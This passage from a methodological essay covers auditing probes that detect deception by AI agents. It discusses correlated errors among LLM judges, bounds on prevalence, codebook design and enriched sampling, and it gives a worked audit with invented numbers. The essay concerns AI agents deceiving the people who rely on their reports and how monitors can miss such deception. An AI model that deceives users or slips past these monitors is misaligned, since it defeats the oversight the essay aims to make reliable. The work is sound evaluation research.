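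Human labellers can at least come from different places and professions. LLM judges may share training text, safety policies and learned preferences about style, so several can agree "for the same wrong reason", as Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong 23 percent of the time. If the judges were independent and each right 70 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong on only 4 percent of questions. The higher figure does not prove that the judges shared mistakes, because less accurate judges could also produce it.

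*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) gives more direct evidence from 1,000 chatbot responses, because experts had settled which ones were toxic. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 missed 20, 34 and 66 percent of the toxic responses, respectively. If their errors were independent, all three would have missed the same toxic response in about 4.5 percent of cases, but this happened in 14.2 percent. All three also wrongly flagged the same 4.3 percent of harmless responses, about 16 times the rate expected under independence. These models are old, but newer judges trained on overlapping data could make the same mistakes as each other for the same reason.

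Ba and colleagues look for unreliable verdicts by changing the judging conditions, for example by swapping the order of two answers, and by comparing each judge with a prediction based on the others. The vote was wrong on 6.2 percent of the half of the MMLU questions that their method rated safest, compared with 9.3 percent when they chose the safest half using the uncertainty from Dawid and Skene's model. But their method would still rate a verdict as safe if every judge made the same mistake under every condition.

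### What an auditor can conclude without independence

Chen and colleagues consider the case where judges' errors can be related in any way. Without outside information, the labels then place no limits on prevalence. Any observed pattern of flags could have come from judges whose flags are unrelated to the truth, in which case any prevalence from 0 to 100 percent fits. Assuming that deceptive transcripts attract at least as many flags as honest ones does not help, because the numbers could still be equal.

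Validated error rates do narrow the range. Suppose the auditor has checked a labeller on known cases and is confident that its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*. Then

(share flagged + b − 1) / b ≤ π ≤ share flagged / a

The auditor finds the upper limit by assuming that the labeller raised no false alarms, and the lower limit by assuming that it missed nothing. In the original running example, the labeller flags 67 of 1,000 transcripts. If its sensitivity is at least 0.90 and its specificity at least 0.95, between 18 and 74 transcripts are deceptive. If the auditor can guarantee a specificity of only 0.93, the lower limit drops to zero.

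In the toxicity data, GPT-4's flags limited prevalence to between 50 and 71 percent, and the true figure was 65 percent. Allowing for uncertainty in the validated error rates widened the range to 47 to 74 percent. The other two models did not narrow the range because GPT-4 was the most accurate and set both limits. Adding judges may therefore not narrow these bounds, no matter how often the judges agree.

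If the audit had kept only the number of votes for each response, the first range would have widened to between 35 and 73 percent, because a count doesn't show which models voted. An auditor should therefore store every judge's label. The auditor can also use these labels to calculate a second kind of bound, based on patterns of agreement. Suppose validation shows that at least 90 percent of the transcripts flagged by all three labellers are deceptive. If all three flag the same 101 transcripts in the audit, at least 91 of those are deceptive. This holds even if the labellers copied one another, provided the validated rate applies to the transcripts in the audit.

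### What the latent class means

Suppose labellers respond only to an evasive tone. Of 1,000 transcripts, 200 are deceptive and 200 are evasive, but only 100 are both. Each labeller flags 95 percent of the evasive transcripts and 2 percent of the others, and their errors are independent among transcripts with the same tone.

The model estimates a prevalence of 20 percent, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, which are correct for evasiveness. For deception, each labeller's sensitivity is about 0.49 and specificity about 0.86. If all three labellers flag a transcript, the model puts it in the positive class with a posterior probability above 0.999, but the chance that it is deceptive is 50 percent. Adding a fourth or fifth labeller who also flagged evasiveness would not reveal the problem, because the model would still fit perfectly. The model finds whichever two classes make the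 labellers' errors independent, and the auditor then labels one of them "deceptive".

Spencer, extending a 1988 result by Uebersax, proves that under this kind of mismatch, labellers' real error rates are at least as high as the model's estimates if two conditions hold. The labellers must detect the latent class better than chance, and the true class must give no further information about their labels once the latent class is fixed. The result doesn't cover labeller 1 in the earlier example, whose sensitivity was estimated too low, because labeller 1 could tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones that the model had put in the same class.

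Spencer's clearest illustration is a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, who asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about low or failing grades. By the model's estimates, the first and third questions missed only 2.1 and 1.2 percent of the graduates who had received a D or an F, but university records showed that they missed 26.2 and 25.0 percent. People who conceal or forget a bad grade probably do so however the question is worded, so the latent class was closer to graduates who admit to a bad grade than to graduates who received one.

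Sometimes nobody has settled what the latent class should represent. Spencer also discusses a latent class analysis of 411 burglary and car theft trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. It estimated that juries acquitted 19 percent of guilty defendants. But if a defendant committed the crime and the prosecution failed to prove it, an acquittal is factually wrong and legally correct. The judge and jury heard the same evidence, so their agreement may reflect the strength of the case more than who committed the crime.

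### When labellers hold two concepts

The results in the earlier table could also arise if labellers 2 and 3 shared no mistakes. Suppose 56 of the 800 honest transcripts are sarcastic, and labellers 2 and 3 count sarcasm as deception while labeller 1 does not. By the broader definition, 256 transcripts are deceptive, and every estimate in the table is correct. Labeller 1's sensitivity falls to 0.72 because the model counts about 53 sarcastic transcripts as misses, although labeller 1 was right not to flag them under the narrower definition. The auditor cannot tell from the labels alone whether the other two labellers are making mistakes or using a different concept.

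Anthropologists have a method for such cases called cultural consensus theory. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced it in 1986 to study people's answers to questions about their own culture, for which researchers have no outside answer key. Their model infers the key and each person's competence from the pattern of agreement. It originally assumed one key for everybody, but in 2012 Anders and Batchelder extended it to several keys, so that it sorts people into groups and measures each person's errors against their own group's answers.

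In an audit, such a model could produce one set of labels that counts sarcasm as deception and another that doesn't. The auditor would then read the transcripts where the two sets differ and decide which set matches the target condition. However, each group needs several labellers. In the example, labeller 1 would be alone in a group, so the model could not separate that labeller's mistakes from their concept. The method also works less well for labellers who switch concepts, such as those who judge role-play by the speaker's intent but omissions by their effect.

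A single labeller can also find two labels reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and propose letting raters select every label they consider acceptable. Suppose a person and an LLM judge both think a vague answer could count as either deceptive or honest. If each must choose one label, the person may habitually choose "deceptive" and the judge "honest". A latent class model would treat this as an error by one of them, even though both would select both labels if allowed to.

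Anahtarci (2026) proves in *NL-PAC* that more labels of the usual kind do not resolve ambiguity in the labeling instructions. For example, the comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do. If 10 percent of comments are ambiguous like this, and the labels never show which reading was intended, no method can guarantee an error rate below 5 percent, which flipping a coin on the ambiguous comments already achieves. In a test with a small Qwen model, one wording of a prompt produced measurable ambiguity and a paraphrase produced none, so rewriting a rubric may help more than collecting labels. Anahtarci cautions that the test measured how the model reads the prompt, and people may read it differently.

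### The critics and majority voting

Pepe and Janes conclude from such problems that researchers should avoid latent class analysis when they have only three tests. They object that the target condition has no definition outside the model, that the data cannot fully test the model's assumptions, and that few users can see how the estimates follow from the data. They answered the last objection by deriving explicit formulas. They expect the first two problems to persist with more tests, and write that "one cannot endorse the results" as scientific. In the milder published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to define the disease clearly and to use knowledge of how the tests work to justify their assumptions about dependence.

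Some studies can meet that standard. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared methods for reading one position in a gene and found no convincing evidence that their errors were related. It argues that assuming independent errors is sometimes reasonable. Asselineau and colleagues note that latent class models are popular for infections because a bacterium is either present or absent and the tests detect it directly. Deception is not so clearly defined, and labellers who read the same transcript rely on the same evidence.

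Defenders of latent class models can reply that majority voting, the usual alternative, rests on stronger, unstated assumptions. It weights every labeller equally, which is best when labellers are equally accurate, recognise both classes equally well, and make independent errors. Scoring a probe against the majority vote also assumes that the vote is never wrong. Of these assumptions, a latent class model keeps only independence.

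The reply is correct, but a method with weaker assumptions may not give better estimates when its remaining assumption fails. In the worked example with shared false alarms, the true prevalence is 20 percent and labeller 1's true sensitivity is 0.90. The vote estimates 21 percent and 0.81, while the latent class model estimates 26 percent and 0.72. In the hearing data, both methods gave the same wrong estimate of prevalence, 54 percent. A two-out-of-three vote there classed 42 percent of unimpaired people as impaired and missed 30 percent of impaired people.

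With enough verified examples, the choice between the methods matters less. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used correct answers to adjust the probabilities from panels of 38 to 174 automated judges. After this adjustment, Dawid and Skene's model performed much like a simpler weighting of the judges, and using all the judges generally gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate. Even a judge that is reliably wrong can be informative, because the adjustment can reverse its verdicts. But Li used the correct answers to half of each benchmark, and an auditor can rarely verify whether that many transcripts contain deception.

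## An audit of deception that allows for imperfect labels

An auditor can't remove every wrong label, but can design the audit to show which conclusions depend on the labels. The table lists ten steps in order. Medicine already uses most of them, and AI researchers have tried several, usually on problems other than deception. The steps marked "proposal" still need testing.

| Step | In medicine | On AI models |
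|---|---|---|
| Fix the target condition and rule on hard cases | Standard | Common, though rulings are often incomplete |
| Pilot the codebook | Field trials of diagnostic criteria | Tried on text features and annotation schemas |
| Choose labellers whose errors should differ | Composite references | Tried with LLM judges |
| Keep every label and allow "unclear" | Recommended | Done in part |
| Hide the probe's scores from labellers | Standard | Little direct evidence |
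| Enrich the sample and reweight it | Established | Tested on partly simulated data |
| Add cases known by construction | Patients with confirmed disease | Model organisms |
| Compare vectors across labellers and definitions | No equivalent | Proposal |
| Report accuracy as a range | Established | Tried with LLM judges |
| Fix in advance what would change the verdict | Established for one definition | Proposal for several definitions |

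### Before labelling starts

The auditor should start from the decision the audit will inform, because the right definition of deception depends on that decision. Natarajan and colleagues likewise advise organisations to specify which kinds of deception worry them before they choose a probe. The auditor then writes down whether each hard case counts as deception, including role-play, sarcasm, silence and statements that are true but misleading.

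*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion between AI agents, lacked such a ruling. An automated scorer and human raters both judged whether one agent had offered to change its proposal. The scorer counted an offer made at any point in the conversation, but raters consistently stopped counting once the other agent had rejected the proposal, a disagreement that one sentence in the instructions could have settled.

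Labellers should record simple facts, and a fixed rule should use those facts to decide whether the model was deceptive. Labellers could record whether a statement is false, whether the model had information that contradicted it, whether it would mislead the reader, and whether the transcript shows a motive. Casey and colleagues classified their games with a fixed lookup table of this kind, so they could trace disagreements to particular rules. Recording facts also lets auditors apply several definitions of deception without having the transcript read again.

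The codebook (the written instructions for labellers) then needs testing. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) developed a diagnostic for this in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*. To sort sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit each offered a buyer, they split three categories of benefit into nine yes-or-no questions and had five language models answer every question for 4,699 sentences. Most answers were "no", so overall agreement would have looked high even if the questions were poor. The diagnostic therefore examines only sentences for which at least one labeller answered "yes", a restriction that an audit of a rare behaviour also needs.

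The diagnostic checks for questions that labellers answer inconsistently and for overlap between categories that should be mutually exclusive. When asked whether a sentence stated a mandatory requirement, the models split three to two on 38 percent of the sentences examined, perhaps because "mandatory" could mean legally, contractually or operationally required. Of the sentences that fitted any category, 45 percent fitted at least two.

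Vague questions need tighter definitions, and overlapping categories need either a rule for which one takes precedence or an option to choose more than one. Five human experts labelled 389 of the sentences and disagreed most at the category boundary where the models' answers showed the most overlap. This supports the diagnostic, although the experts chose categories rather than answering the nine questions.

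Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, describe a system that proposes features of a text, writes an operational codebook entry for each, and keeps a feature only if two language models from different companies reach a kappa of at least 0.70 when applying its entry. When people applied the entries on two tasks, their average kappas were 0.69 and 0.68, compared with 0.27 and 0.45 for concepts from an earlier method without this test. However, on five features that required careful reading, the models' average kappa was 0.75 and people's was 0.39, so people should take part in the pilot. The features describe text rather than directions in activation space, and the study does not show whether clearer entries produce better probes.

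Requiring a kappa of at least 0.70 in a balanced pilot is also too lenient when the behaviour is rare. The labellers in the running example would meet this requirement, yet most of their flags in the audit are wrong.

Strict rules can also leave out important information. A classifier using only Wang and colleagues' features had a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on a set of deceptive reviews, compared with 0.86 for one using a full numerical representation of the text. An auditor should not drop a kind of deception from the codebook just because labellers find it hard to agree on.

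### Collecting the labels

Using several labellers helps most when they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked LLM judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges, built from five small open-weight models, made so many of the same errors that they gave only as much information as about 3.5 independent judges.

Models from different companies still tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining frontier models with small open-weight ones gave more independent information, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate on that benchmark, at 91.5 percent against 93.3 percent for the three frontier models alone. The auditor should therefore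 measure both the accuracy and the shared errors of possible labellers on examples with trusted labels.

For deception, it may help more to give labellers different evidence. One could read the conversation as the user saw it, while another also reads the tool logs. This is untested, and it only makes sense if both labellers apply the same definition of deception.

Labellers should not see the probe's scores, because the scores could influence the labels used to test the probe (incorporation bias). The raters in *Inter-Agent Influence* first answered questions about a transcript, then saw the automated scorer's findings and said whether each was correct. When two raters agreed with each other, they also agreed with the scorer 84 percent of the time in the first part and 94 percent in the second. The two parts asked different questions, so seeing the findings may explain only some of the increase.

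The auditor should store every labeller's original answers, including those that change after discussion. Oesterling and colleagues could model how each labeller interpreted the rules only because their data included individual labels.

Labellers also need an "unclear" option, with a note of whether the transcript lacks evidence or the definition does not settle the case. Without one, doubtful cases are put in other categories or left out of the data. The LLM judge in Asad and colleagues' study treats a response as non-deceptive when the evidence is insufficient. In a test on political censorship, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only responses that a judge had scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100, so the result covers only clear cases.

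Because deception is rare, a simple random sample wastes most of the labellers' time. The auditor can instead sample a larger share of the suspicious transcripts and a smaller share of the rest, then weight each sampled transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection. Every transcript must have some chance of selection, because the sample can't represent transcripts that could never be picked. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes a medical study that similarly combines an enriched sample with an ordinary one.

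Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, combine a weighted human audit with automatic labels. Suppose an LLM judge labels a transcript honest, but a person who had a one in ten chance of reading it labels it deceptive. The auditor adds ten deceptive transcripts to the judge's total, because the one the person read represents ten like it. If the human labels are right, the corrected total is right on average, even if the judge is poor.

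They tested this on partly simulated data, using labels for whether four AI agents had completed their tasks. The estimated success rates were off by less than 0.003 on average. The usual shortcut is to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to every agent. Its estimates were off by as much as 0.245, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. A judge's error rates can vary greatly between kinds of transcript. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which one judge's sensitivity fell from 0.84 on the shortest third of transcripts to 0.18 on the longest.

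Finally, the auditor should mix in some cases constructed so that their true labels are known, without telling the labellers which they are. The model organisms that Cooney and colleagues built would suit this, because the researchers checked that the hidden beliefs affected the models' behaviour on other tasks. If a labeller catches 54 of 60 known lies, the 95 percent interval for that labeller's sensitivity runs from about 79 to 96 percent. The auditor should exclude the known cases from the prevalence estimate. Labellers' error rates on these cases may also understate their error rates on real ones, if constructed lies are easier to spot.

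### From labels to a verdict

The auditor fits one concept vector for each labeller and each definition, then reports the angles between the vectors, corrected for sampling noise. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* similarly compares five probe directions for each behaviour, but those directions come from different fitting methods, not different labels.

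To compare accuracy, the auditor should score one fixed probe against every set of labels. Jayabahu gives similar advice for comparing experimental conditions. If the auditor refitted the probe each time, a reader could not tell whether the labels or the new fit had changed the score.

The auditor next estimates the labellers' error rates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests starting with a model that assumes independent errors, then checking whether the labels are still correlated after allowing for the estimated true class. The auditor should repeat the estimate allowing for shared mistakes, even if the check finds no remaining correlation, because a model that assumes independence can fit perfectly and still be wrong. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the true rate was 0.525 and the estimate under independence was 0.502. Allowing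 for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597.

Labels alone cannot show how much dependence to allow for, so the auditor has to set a limit using known cases, human checks or a range chosen beforehand. If the auditor cannot justify a limit, Ameur and colleagues recommend publishing the independence estimate with a curve that shows how the estimate changes as dependence grows, and drawing no conclusion about which agent is better.

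An auditor testing whether one probe beats another should treat each transcript, rather than each judge's vote, as one observation. Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as separate observations produced a significant difference in up to 28 percent of comparisons where a test that counted items did not.

Audit results should show unclear cases separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a separate row for patients whose test result is unclear, and a cautious main estimate that counts those results against the test. In an audit, the label is unclear more often than the test result. Six counts are enough: the numbers of deceptive, honest and unclear transcripts among those flagged and among those not flagged. For a cautious estimate, the auditor can count unclear transcripts as false alarms if they were flagged and as misses if they were not.

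Before anyone sees the labels, the auditor should also write down what result would change the verdict. Medical researchers commonly set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* recommends stating such hypotheses in advance so that researchers cannot search the data for a flattering result. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, QUADAS-3, the successor to QUADAS-2, calls for separate assessments when a study has several target conditions and each matters to the question.

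An audit could extend this to rival definitions of deception. The auditor would accept a conclusion only if it held across the whole range of estimates under every definition. If it held under one definition and failed under another, the auditor would report that the conclusion reverses depending on the definition. If a range included values both above and below the minimum, the auditor would leave the question open.

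### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 10,000 transcripts from an AI agent, with the same mix as the running example, so 200 are strategically deceptive. The company wants to choose between two probes, each of which flags 500 transcripts. Researchers fitted the "falsehood probe" to labels for believed-false statements and the "intent probe" to labels for strategic deception. The true groups, which the auditor does not see, are as follows:

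| Group | Transcripts | Flagged by falsehood probe | Flagged by intent probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 120 | 100 | 70 |
| Misleading truths | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Sarcasm, fiction and announced falsehoods | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |

Together, the probes flag 850 different transcripts. Three people label all 850, plus a random tenth of the other 9,150, without knowing which ones were flagged. Each transcript from the random tenth counts ten times. These 1,765 transcripts include about 182 deceptive ones, compared with about 35 in a simple random sample of the same size.

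The auditor fixes three definitions. The main one is strategic deception, because the company relies on the agent's reports. The others are the traditional lie and the believed-false statement. The auditor also writes down two claims to test:

1. At least 10 percent of each probe's flags are correct, so either probe is useful for choosing transcripts for people to read.
2. The falsehood probe catches more deception than the intent probe.

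The reporting table gives estimates for the whole set of 10,000, with ranges in brackets.

| | Traditional lie | Strategic deception (main) | Believed-false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive transcripts | 120 | 200 | 420 |
| Falsehood probe: correct flags out of 500 | 100 (80 to 115) | 110 (85 to 130) | 340 (320 to 360) |
| Intent probe: correct flags out of 500 | 70 (55 to 85) | 140 (115 to 170) | 130 (115 to 150) |
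| Falsehood probe's lead | +30 (+15 to +40) | −30 (−45 to −15) | +210 (+190 to +225) |
| Missed by both probes | 10 (1 to 56) | 20 (2 to 72) | 70 (28 to 144) |
| Falsehood probe: sensitivity | 83% (55 to 91) | 55% (37 to 64) | 81% (68 to 90) |
| Intent probe: sensitivity | 58% (36 to 67) | 70% (51 to 80) | 31% (24 to 38) |
| Unclear, among the 850 flagged | 25 | 60 | 30 |

The ranges for correct flags allow for independent and shared labelling mistakes, and for counting unclear transcripts as deceptive or not. The auditor calculates one probe's lead over the other separately under each set of assumptions, because a labelling mistake often affects both probes. The range for missed transcripts reflects only random sampling error, because the auditor assumes the panel's labels for those transcripts are correct. The sensitivity ranges combine labelling and sampling uncertainty.

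The claim about triage holds under every definition. Even at the lowest estimate, 55 of the intent probe's 500 flags, or 11 percent, are correct. Someone who read transcripts at random would find deception in between 1 and 4 percent of them, depending on the definition.

Which probe is better depends on the definition of deception. The falsehood probe leads under two definitions, but it trails throughout the range under the main one because it finds few misleading truths. The auditor should choose a probe based on the purpose of the audit, not on how many definitions favor it. A company that relies on the agent's reports should choose the intent probe and state that this choice depends on counting misleading truths as deception. For a researcher who wants to find statements that the model believes are false, the falsehood probe is clearly better.

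Suppose that, after correction, two labellers' vectors under the main definition are 10 degrees apart, and the vectors for strategic deception and believed-false statements are 50 degrees apart. The reversal then depends more on the definition than on who applied it.

Under the main definition, the table doesn't show whether the falsehood probe catches at least half of the deception, because its range runs from 37 to 64 percent. Labelling more of the unflagged transcripts would narrow that range but wouldn't affect the comparison between the probes, which depends only on transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

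### Cost and rarity

Three labellers would need about 440 hours for the worked audit at five minutes per reading. Many teams do far less labelling. *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of deception in long interactions, calls full annotation costly and checks its LLM judge on ten conversations that three experts had labelled. Kappa was 0.73, but ten conversations are too few to show how the judge handles different kinds of deception. Liu and colleagues used a small human-labelled sample to choose the LLM judge for the 5,040 responses they evaluated.

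An auditor can cut the cost without relying on the judge alone. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, having humans audit a random 12 percent of the cases kept the average error in estimated success rates at about 0.02. Testing a codebook with LLMs is also cheap. Wang and colleagues' whole procedure cost $5 to $15 for 1,000 texts, although it took three to ten hours. The full design makes most sense when a company would act on the answer, for example by removing human review.

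Deception is harder to audit when it is rare. If people read 1,000 random transcripts and find no deception, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or 30 of the company's 10,000 transcripts. The audit can then measure false alarms, but it can estimate sensitivity only from constructed cases. The auditor should report results from those cases separately, not as performance in ordinary use.

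An auditor may also want to keep reading cases until the result looks clear, but ordinary confidence intervals do not allow for this. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated nominal 95 percent intervals after every case, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5 percent of simulations. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5 percent, but were wider.

### Triage without a settled definition

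Some people will object that a probe used for triage does not need a settled concept of deception. Smith and colleagues write that a detector with "any signal at all" could help reduce risk, for instance by alerting developers to suspicious reasoning. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* suggests using a probe that catches most lies as a first stage, together with narrower probes that help decide which detector should examine each statement next.

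The objection is largely right about choosing which transcripts to read. In the worked audit, both probes pass that test under all three definitions. But the choice of probe determines which deception people see. The falsehood probe flags only 10 of the 80 misleading truths, so reviewers who read only flagged transcripts never see the other 70. The company also needs a definition of deception once it treats unflagged transcripts as safe or reports how often its agent deceives people.

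A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most positive cases when a team can tolerate few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 57 percent of positive cases at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 19 percent at a threshold that allowed them on 1 percent. Even a team that only wants triage should therefore measure the probe at the threshold it will use.

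### Where a small team should start

A small team should begin by writing a one-page definition of deception that says how to label the hard cases. It should then draw 100 random transcripts that the probe flagged and 100 that it did not, shuffle them, and have two people label all 200 separately, with an "unclear" option and without seeing the probe's scores. At five minutes per transcript, the labeling takes about 33 hours in total for both people.

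If 22 of the 100 flagged transcripts are deceptive, as would be typical for the falsehood probe under the main definition, the 95 percent interval for the proportion of flagged transcripts that are deceptive runs from about 14 to 31 percent. Labelling mistakes aside, that is enough to show the probe is useful for triage. The unflagged transcripts would probably contain about one deceptive case, so the team should not publish a sensitivity estimate.

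The two labellers should then go through their disagreements together, keeping their original labels. If most of the disagreements involve one kind of case, such as omissions, the team should decide how to label it and test the reworded instructions on fresh transcripts before paying for more labels.
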